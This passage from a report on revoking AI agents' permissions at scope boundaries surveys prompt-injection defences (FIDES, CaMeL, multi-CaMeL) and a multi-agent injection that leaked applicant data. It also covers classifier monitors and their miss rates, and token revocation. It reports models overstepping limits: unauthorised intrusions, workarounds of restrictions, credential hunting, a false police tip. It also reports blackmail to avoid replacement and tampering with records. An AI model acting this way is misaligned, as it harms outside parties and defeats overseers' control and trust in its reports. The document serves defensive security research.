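| Plain agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks, no attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the plain agent, but the agent could complete only about a fifth of the Slack tasks. Travel tasks were an exception because the policies let the agent use many of the travel tools after reading untrusted content, as long as no confidential data leaked.

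FIDES recovers some of the lost work by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If the email has to be summarised, a second, *quarantined* model with no tools does it. The planning model can also open the variable, but doing so lowers that model's label.

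No attack succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, but 21 did with them off, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. The checks cause fewer task failures with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the plain agent did with checks.

Many of the remaining failures were on tasks the policy was meant to block, such as banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. One task unexpectedly succeeded because the agent never crossed the boundary. It had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount alone, without opening the untrusted subject line, so it kept its authority to change the password.

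FIDES also has a way to let a little untrusted information through. The quarantined model can answer a question with only "yes" or "no", and a policy may accept that answer in a consequential decision because one bit is too small to hold a planted instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still have large effects. If the question is whether somebody has approved a draft for release outside the organisation, an attacker needs only a false "yes". A short answer can express less, but whoever supplies it still needs the authority to approve the release.

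### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a short program before reading anything untrusted. An interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy uses that record to allow or deny each tool call. The planning model never reads the data, so it cannot lose any authority by reading it.

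*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands later reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

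Garby and colleagues also found a gap in how CaMeL tracks labels. Its interpreter marks a variable as secret if the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret, but an unchanged variable can also reveal the secret. For example, a program might set "rich" to true and change it to false only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so "rich" stays true and never gets the secret label. The program can then email an outsider if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. Their own system closes this gap, and they proved its security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

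Limits on actions also do well in this kind of test. *Bounded Agents* reports no successful attacks in a comparison on AgentDojo, and its agent completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87% of workspace tasks while under attack. The comparison simulated a person approving some actions and used a newer model than Costa and colleagues did, so the figures do not show that action limits work better than labels.

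### Reading without losing permissions

An agent that browses the web loses its permissions almost at once under the low-water-mark rule. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, with attacks planted in users' posts. An agent that tracked labels but read the pages directly needed a person's approval for every tool call.

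Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, isolates the agent by replacing the text of users' posts with variables, while leaving the site's own buttons and menus readable. In that test, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The same attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the tasks were easy to isolate, since an agent can upvote or comment on a post without knowing what it says.

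Isolation is harder when work passes from one agent to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, send a summary of job applicants over Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, and neither planning model read the planted text. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the summary, as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

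The label disappeared at the handover, much as Alice's name disappeared from the mail credential. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and stops agents from putting any tool output into the instructions.

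Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, though they warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

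*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate desktop programs through the screen. The planning model has to prepare branches for what might appear there. Three models each completed between 65% and 68% of 60 tasks when given five attempts per task. An attacker who controls part of the screen may still be able to influence which branch the agent follows.

#### Endorsing untrusted data

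Sometimes the agent cannot choose its next step without reading the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list that arrived in an email, and each item needs a consequential action. If the agent simply reads the email, it loses its authority to act, and a person must approve all ten actions. Under Prudentia, the agent can instead ask the user to *endorse* the email by confirming once that it is trustworthy. Reading the email then does not lower the agent's label.

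Kolluri and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of the tasks without human help, compared with 50% for FIDES and 36% for a plain agent with labels. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES but needed about half as many approvals, 19 compared with 37 across the tasks that each completed. Prudentia also gives its planning model the policies in advance, so endorsement accounts for only part of the improvement.

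Endorsement fails if the endorsed data is malicious. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose plan specifies which data to endorse before the agent reads any of it. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. Removing endorsement blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from completing the task when the file is genuine.

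The invoice agent has the same problem with every invoice, because each one is a payment request from outside the company. A label can record that an invoice came from outside, but not whether the supplier really sent it. If the manager endorses a batch that contains a forgery, the supplier list and the spending total still have to limit the company's losses.

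## Who notices the crossing, and what agents do at a boundary

An agent that crosses a boundary keeps its permissions until something detects the crossing. When the invoice agent tries to open the payroll folder, it might recognise that the folder is out of bounds and report the attempt. A second model could read the request and judge whether the finance manager would have approved it. Or a fixed check at the enforcement point could compare the folder's location with a written rule. The agent has the most information about its reasons and the fixed check has the least, but the agent's judgement is the one in doubt.

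### The agent as its own observer

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model could detect the boundary only by working out from what it encountered that it was no longer in a simulation. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, so an agent can sometimes act as its own check.

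Better information did not always help. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited the transcript of one run to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was outside a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still went on the offensive.

The same model, Mythos 5, crossed a boundary in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and this time the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and its instructions were to break into something, so the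 figure is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would exceed its scope.

In more ordinary work the rate seems to be far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports circumvention of restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. But a completion is a single response, and a long task needs many. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and circumventions were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one. The reported figure also excludes any circumventions that the monitoring missed.

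An agent's own report is still worth having. In the four incidents, the models never tried to conceal what they had done. But a company should be careful about using such a report to trigger forfeiture, because an agent could then keep its permissions by staying silent about its crossing.

### A second model that judges each action

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many were clicking without reading. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a second model, called a classifier. The classifier first answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons through the case before making a final decision.

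The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, because they can contain planted instructions. For the payroll attempt, the classifier would receive the manager's instructions and the request to open a payroll file. It would not receive the odd ledger entry, so the agent's hunch could not affect its decision either way.

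A sub-agent's instructions come from another agent, but they look like a user's instructions to a classifier that monitors only the sub-agent, so everything in them seems authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks a task when one agent hands it to another. It checks again when the results come back, because the sub-agent may have read something malicious while working, but this second check only attaches a warning.

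#### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on tool calls from its own employees' work, on a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, including one in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

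besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harsher test. It used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a program's code or cancelling a running job. Each placed things the agent was authorised to change next to things it was not. Another Claude model, with people verifying its work, then judged whether each of the agent's 253 actions was within bounds.

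| Test set | Forbidden or dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | – |
| 253 actions in the harsher test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% and the 81% measure different things, as besthub.dev points out. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The harsher test deliberately uses cases close to the line. With only 52 actions, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The harsher test may be the better guide for a company that keeps its payroll folder beside its invoice folder.

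When Anthropic examined the misses among its real cases, the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Similarly, if the finance manager had told the invoice agent to sort out anything that didn't match, a classifier might treat that as permission to read payroll. A second model is useful because it can estimate what a person meant, which a folder rule cannot do, but most of its mistakes are in those estimates.

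#### A person instead of a classifier

Human reviewers did worse than auto mode in a study for which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew it was a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

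Combining the testers with auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through, so a system that required both to approve a command would still have missed 110 of the 1,053.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

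#### What the error rates mean for forfeiture

If a single flag ended all of an agent's authority, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would cause problems. An agent that made 200 harmless tool calls would have about a 55% chance of losing its authority by mistake, if the errors were independent. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Some of those blocks were surely correct, but a single-flag rule would have ended all of those sessions.

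Anthropic avoids this by refusing the action first and stopping the agent only later. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. If there is nobody to ask, the system ends the process. This is close to the limit on attempts discussed earlier, and the last step is forfeiture for that process.

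The current version returns to manual approval after the same number of blocks. Judging by the testers' record, this gives the decision to a weaker reviewer. But a person who has just learned that the agent was blocked three times in a row has good reason to check more carefully than someone answering a routine request.

Anthropic uses a stricter rule in its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Among these systems, this is the closest deployed equivalent of the Roman rule, because no person has to decide first and the model also loses the chance to do the permitted parts of the task. Few honest tasks require an escape attempt, but unexpected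 internet access is a weaker reason to end a task, since the model may have done nothing wrong if a misconfiguration opened the connection.

### Complete mediation

A fixed check on a folder's location does not require guessing about consent, but it can only catch requests that pass through it. Security engineers use the term *complete mediation* for the requirement that every protected operation pass the check each time, whatever route it takes. Surapani and colleagues apply this to agents by treating each tool call as a separate decision, so that a broad credential issued at the start of a task does not by itself authorize every later call.

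Claude Code's auto mode lets some operations through on fixed rules without sending them to its classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. In the harsher test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 forbidden actions that auto mode missed were among those 93, so even a perfect classifier could not have caught them.

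Anthropic sensibly reasons that reading a file changes nothing and that programmers can review and reverse an edit to their own project. But nobody can undo the disclosure of confidential records. If the payroll folder were inside the project folder, the agent could open it without the request reaching the classifier.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written a rule of their own that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

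#### Effects inside a tool

A check on every tool call can still miss what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang point out that one action by an agent may affect other tools, other agents and outside services. Suppose the invoice agent has a tool called "match invoices", which takes a folder's location as input.

1. The agent calls the tool and names the invoice folder.
2. The enforcement point compares the location with its list and lets the call through.
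3. The tool cannot read a scanned invoice, so it sends the scan to a text-recognition service run by another company.
4. The tool cannot identify one payee, so it looks up the name in the payroll records, using a key of its own.
5. The tool returns a list of matches.

The enforcement point recorded one permitted call. It did not record the third and fourth steps, which both went outside the agent's scope. Zhou and Zhang treat disclosing a document to a hosted service as a separate decision that needs its own permission, even when the agent was allowed to read the document.

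The obvious remedy is to check closer to the effect. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide tools under the Model Context Protocol. Either kind of control can stop a tool that behaves differently from its description, but somebody must first translate "pay approved suppliers" into web addresses and file locations. The text-recognition service is harder still to control, because once the scan is on another company's computers, the invoice company can no longer check what happens to it.

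Who crossed the boundary also matters. The agent made a permitted call, and the tool's programmer decided that the tool would look in payroll. The company should stop using the tool, but ending the agent's authority would penalize the agent for something it could not have detected.

#### When the check fails

An enforcement point can lose contact with the service that holds the rules. Bucci, Caballero and Karp write in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that most systems proceed when they cannot complete a check. They argue that systems should deny the action by default, with exceptions only where designers have justified them, as in emergency access.

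If the check fails open at 15:20, the agent reads the payroll records and no component logs a crossing. If it fails closed, the agent cannot open the folder, but the company should not count the failed check as a crossing. Otherwise a two-minute network fault could end the permissions of every agent in the company, even though none had done anything wrong. The enforcement point must therefore be able to return three results, "inside", "outside" and "unknown", and only "outside" should trigger forfeiture.

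### Crossings that nobody recorded

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts what Claude models did at boundaries on real websites and systems into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

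Most of these behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The restrictions blocked the direct approach, at least at first, but Claude treated the block as an obstacle within the task rather than the end of its authority to pursue it. A system that only refuses relies on the agent to interpret the refusal correctly.

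On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

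*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The tip had been in the site's records throughout, but nothing there identified it as an action that an AI agent should not have taken. A log of what an agent did is therefore not enough for automatic forfeiture. Some component has to compare the action with the agent's limits while the agent still has authority to lose.

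Even if Anthropic had had a rule that any model submitting a false report to a public authority would immediately lose its web access, on 18 July the model would have kept its access and gone on to the next web page. Verres similarly went on governing Sicily after his alleged night visits to Rome.

Searching old records can reveal crossings long after they happen. Anthropic found three of the four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

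A developer can use a search like this to learn which boundaries its models cross and to notify the people affected, but the search cannot take authority away from a run that finished seven months earlier. The company could still use the finding to restrict the next run. That would be revocation rather than an automatic end, because somebody would have to decide how far the old evidence applied to a new agent, which might have a different model and different instructions.

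### Power left after a credential is lost

Bucci and colleagues warn that an agent that loses authority in the middle of a task will carry on if it has no way to refer the matter to someone else. That warning is sound, but they also write that a person in the same position stops, and people don't always. Frank Weaver kept working as Glenville's clerk after he had lost the post, and Caesar's soldiers kept obeying him after his authority had ended.

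In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a service refused an agent's credential partway through a task. The agent searched settings and configuration files for another credential, which could have belonged to a different task, instead of asking for permission. In another case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A system that only closed the internal drive would have made matters worse, because Claude could still have published the report.

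If the company's system cancels the invoice agent's payment token at 15:20, the agent loses one way to pay. But suppose it can read a settings file where somebody has left a password for the bank's website, and a second agent in the finance department makes urgent payments whenever another agent asks. The invoice agent then still has two ways to send money, even though it no longer has the authority to pay anyone.

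The company can work out an agent's reach with a simple procedure:

The procedure starts with the credentials and open sessions the agent has. It adds every credential the agent can find or obtain with them, and every agent or service that will act at the agent's request. It repeats this step until nothing new appears.

Forfeiture has to cover everything on the resulting list, which in the example contains the payment token, the ledger and folder keys, the bank password and the second agent's power to pay. The company cannot cancel them all in the same way. Other people may need the second agent, so it should keep its own credentials but refuse requests from the invoice agent.

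The list is hard to complete for two reasons. An agent may hold permissions from several tasks, and Bucci and colleagues warn that it can combine them to do more than anyone who granted them intended. It may also have brought in a sub-agent without its user's approval. The log then records the first agent's authorised work but not that it extended its authority to another agent, so a list compiled from the log will be incomplete.

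It is easier to keep the list short from the beginning. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, in which an intermediary makes requests for the agent and never gives it a reusable credential. An agent that has no credential cannot pass it to a sub-agent or keep it after the task. If all of the invoice agent's calls also go through one enforcement point, the company can record there that the agent has lost its authority and block every later call, without first finding each key. This works only if mediation is complete, meaning that no call can bypass the enforcement point. With the bank password in the settings file, the agent could still bypass it if it could open the bank's website in an ordinary browser.

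### Does a warning change what the agent does?

A company could tell the invoice agent, "If you try to open anything outside the invoice folder, you will lose all your permissions." Whether the warning would help depends on why the agent would otherwise cross the boundary. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons: the agent is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, planted text has redirected it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own.

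The warning is most likely to deter an overeager agent. Such an agent needs its permissions to finish the reconciliation, so opening the payroll folder would put that task at risk. An agent that has honestly misread a boundary will not apply the warning to what it is doing. An agent taken over by planted text may need only one successful action, in which case losing its permissions afterwards does not hinder the attacker.

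Threatening an agent that is pursuing its own goal could backfire. The Jerusalem Post reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, after reading in company emails that it was about to be shut down, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

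These tests measure only indirectly how agents respond to the threat of losing permissions. Replacement is a larger loss than losing a folder key, the scenarios gave the model damaging information to use, and the model is an old one. In a later set of case studies, Anthropic notes that it has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but those studies still include agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts. Announcing a penalty for recorded crossings gives such an agent a reason to interfere with the record, so a company that does this should keep the record where the agent cannot change it.

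There is better evidence for giving agents accurate information. The GPT model in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* rarely went ahead without authority once it could look up its current status. In that case the authority had already changed, and the model was not responding to a threat. The result still suggests that a company should first make sure its agents can find out their limits. This will not be enough for every agent, since Mythos 5 acknowledged the danger and carried on.

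A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of warning agents that they will lose permissions from the effect of describing the boundary to them. Researchers would give the same tasks to three groups of agents. The first would receive only the tasks, the second would also receive an exact description of the boundary, and the third would receive the description and the warning. If the third group crossed less often than the second, the warning would explain the difference. The researchers would also need to count how often each group tampered with records, looked for a second route or abandoned permitted work, because an agent that stopped opening invoices to avoid losing its permissions would fail to reconcile them.

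## Ending a permission everywhere it is held

When the invoice agent tries to open the payroll folder at 15:20, the enforcement point in front of the file service can block the request and record that the agent has forfeited its authority. But the ledger and the payment service run on other machines, and each accepts a token the agent already has. Until those services also refuse the agent's requests, it can keep writing ledger entries and paying suppliers.

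### Why a token outlives the authority behind it

Many access tokens are *self-contained*. The server that issues a token, called the issuer, writes the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time into it and signs it digitally. A service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This makes the check fast, but it does not show whether the agent lost its authority ten minutes ago.

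*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study of Microsoft's sign-in service by the German security company ERNW, gives a typical case. An administrator suspects that an intruder is using an employee's account, so she disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The intruder can't get another access token, but the one he has may keep working for up to 90 minutes. Similarly, Microsoft warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond after somebody deletes a user's account.

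Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for valid credentials that continue to authorise actions after their purpose has ended. Routine renewal does not prevent this, because a program can refresh its token at 3 a.m. without anyone reconsidering whether the job approved at 9 the previous morning should still be running.

Suppose the issuer gave the invoice agent a 60-minute ledger token at 15:10, and the agent makes one call a second. It crosses the boundary at minute 10, with 50 minutes left:

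> 50 minutes × 60 calls a minute = 3,000 further calls

The ledger would accept every one of them that fits the permissions written in the token.

### Shorter lifetimes and leases

In the worst case, an agent with 5-minute tokens renews just before the crossing and can make up to 300 more calls. If it is equally likely to cross at any point in a token's life, the average is 150. Both figures assume that the issuer refuses the next renewal, so the enforcement point at the file service has to report the crossing to the issuer before the agent asks to renew.

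Each agent then needs 12 renewals an hour instead of one, and a brief fault at the issuer is more likely to interrupt legitimate work. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and concluded that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, argues that time limits work poorly for fast-moving agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. An agent with a token good for 50 calls can make at most 50 after it crosses the boundary, however fast it works. If several services accept the same token, they need a shared count of calls, just as the agent's spending limit needed a shared total.

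A *lease* is a right that lapses unless somebody keeps renewing it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server gives a computer the right to rely on its copy for a short term, during which nobody may change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server does not have to reach it, but waits for the term to run out and then lets somebody else change the file.

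A company could give its agents 30-second leases, which a central control service renews as long as its records show no crossing. After the payroll attempt, the control service stops renewing the agent's lease, and within 30 seconds every service that requires a current lease refuses the agent. Forfeiture therefore takes effect within one lease term.

Leases work better than revocation messages when the network fails, because an agent loses its authority if a renewal is lost but keeps it if a revocation message is lost. But a one-minute fault also stops every agent that did nothing wrong, at least until renewals resume. Leases also depend on accurate clocks. If the payment service's clock is two minutes slow, the service may accept an expired lease for another 120 calls. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as proof that authority has ended only if the time source is trustworthy, the clock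 error has a stated limit, and the expiry covers any work the holder has already passed on.

### Conditions written into the token

A *macaroon*, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, lets any holder add conditions, called caveats, that later holders cannot remove. It uses a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and some text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. For a token with an identifier *id* and two caveats, the codes are:

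> *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
>
> *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "folder = invoices")
>
> *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time before 15:25")

The issuer and the service that checks the token keep the key *K*. A holder gets the identifier, the text of the caveats and only the last code, *s*₂. The holder can add a caveat by using *s*₂ as the key for the next code, but cannot remove the time limit without *s*₁, which cannot practically be computed from *s*₂. The service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the final code with the one it received, and tests each caveat.

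Without contacting the issuer, the invoice agent could use this to give a sub-agent a token that opens a single invoice. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with a method for choosing each agent's permissions based on the meaning of its task. Passing a macaroon along can never add permissions, but the method may still choose too many initially.

A service can check a time or a folder by itself, but it cannot check whether the agent has left its scope. Macaroons allow a caveat that requires fresh proof from another party, so the company could require a statement from its control service, no more than 30 seconds old, that the agent has not left its scope. This is in effect another lease, with the same delay and dependence on the control service.

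Adding a caveat to a copy also leaves the original token unchanged, and ending the agent's authority does not affect the copies. If the agent hands a sub-agent a narrower token at 15:15 and crosses the boundary at 15:20, the sub-agent's token still passes every test written into it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved", because holders can pass tokens on without the issuer's involvement. The company could end every token derived from *K* by discarding the key, but any other agents whose tokens came from *K* would also lose access.

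### Asking the issuer at every use

The gap closes if the service checks the token with the issuer at each call, which OAuth standardizes as token introspection. The token can then be a meaningless reference number that the service has to look up. OAuth also has a standard for revoking tokens, but as ERNW points out, a revocation request goes to the issuer and not to the services that accept the token. If those services never check with the issuer, it can record the revocation correctly and still not stop any calls.

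If every use requires a lookup, the agent can make none of the 3,000 further calls once the issuer has recorded the crossing. A call already in progress can still get through. The payment service might receive the answer "valid" a few milliseconds before the issuer records the crossing, and then send the payment. Bucci and colleagues consider this race between use and revocation unavoidable.

The drawback is that every service now depends on the issuer. One agent making a call a second causes 3,600 lookups an hour, compared with 12 renewals under 5-minute tokens. Microsoft's sign-in service does not offer introspection because, ERNW reports, the company considers an extra round trip for every call too expensive at its scale. An outage is a worse problem than the extra lookups. If services cannot reach the issuer for five minutes, refusing unchecked tokens stops every agent in the company,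 and accepting them gives the agent that crossed the boundary up to 300 more calls.

A service could also store each answer for ten seconds. This would cut lookups by about 90%, but the agent could make up to ten more calls after its permission ended. That is probably worthwhile for reading invoices but not for sending money.

### Signals between services

The issuer can notify services when something changes, rather than wait for them to check. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a standard set of messages for this. A transmitter, such as a sign-in service, sends a message about a user, device or session, and a receiver, such as an email service, can use it to reduce or end access. The profile explicitly covers "robotic users" as well as people.

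The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for products that exchange these messages, describes three events, which are a revoked session, a changed credential, and a device that no longer meets the organisation's rules. None is specific to an agent leaving its scope, so a company would have to report the payroll attempt as one of the three, most naturally a revoked session.

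Microsoft's implementation is the best documented. Its sign-in service notifies certain other services of events such as an administrator disabling an account or revoking its refresh tokens. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but says it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day. ERNW measured the delays for four Microsoft services by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

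| Arrangement | Further calls possible at one a second |
|---|---|
| 60-minute token with 50 minutes left | 3,000 |
| 5-minute token | At most 300 |
| 30-second lease | At most 30 |
| Signal, usual delay at SharePoint and Teams | 10 to 40 |
| Signal, slow cases at Exchange | About 300 |
| Signal, 15-minute delay | 900 |
| Lookup with the issuer at every call | None, except a call already in progress |

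A change of network address took effect immediately in every test ERNW ran. When a client moved outside the permitted range, all four services refused its next request. According to Microsoft's documentation, each service already has a copy of the location rule and checks the address of each request against it. The service that detects the crossing can therefore refuse the request without waiting for a message. The payroll attempt could work this way for the file service, but the ledger and the payment service would still depend on information from elsewhere.

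#### What the signals do not reach

Because the signals are supposed to end access quickly, Microsoft lets tokens subject to them last up to 28 hours. If the invoice agent had such a token and its crossing of the boundary matched none of the listed events, it could make 100,200 further calls. ERNW found that 33 services supported the signals, but only 7 of them issued the longer-lived tokens.

Those 33 were among 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, so about 95% showed no support. Even at a service that supports the signals, the program requesting a token chooses whether to get one that responds to them. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often request tokens that don't respond, and an intruder with a stolen refresh token may be able to do the same. The company has to make this choice for its agents, because an agent about to lose its permissions could otherwise pick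 a token that nobody can revoke.

Support for software accounts is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to Microsoft's cloud data. Access is revoked when somebody disables or deletes the account, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. To use these events for forfeiture, the company's system would have to disable the agent's entire account automatically after the payroll attempt.

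#### A signal that arrives and changes nothing

A service can receive a revocation and still accept the revoked token. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four enforcement points. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its enforcement points, but both receivers stored the message and reported success. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 later calls went through and changed a file or a database. That share depends only on how the researchers divided the calls, not on how often such faults happen.

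They then let an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini choose its own actions on ten file and database tasks, and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When every enforcement point applied the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, all of which failed. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, it made 344 calls and 145 changes. The agent could tell the two cases apart only by trying calls.

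Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only after every enforcement point on a fixed list has confirmed applying the change and a separate inspection of the files and databases has found no new effects during a set period. An acknowledgement from the receiver shows only that the message reached it.

### One office and many copies

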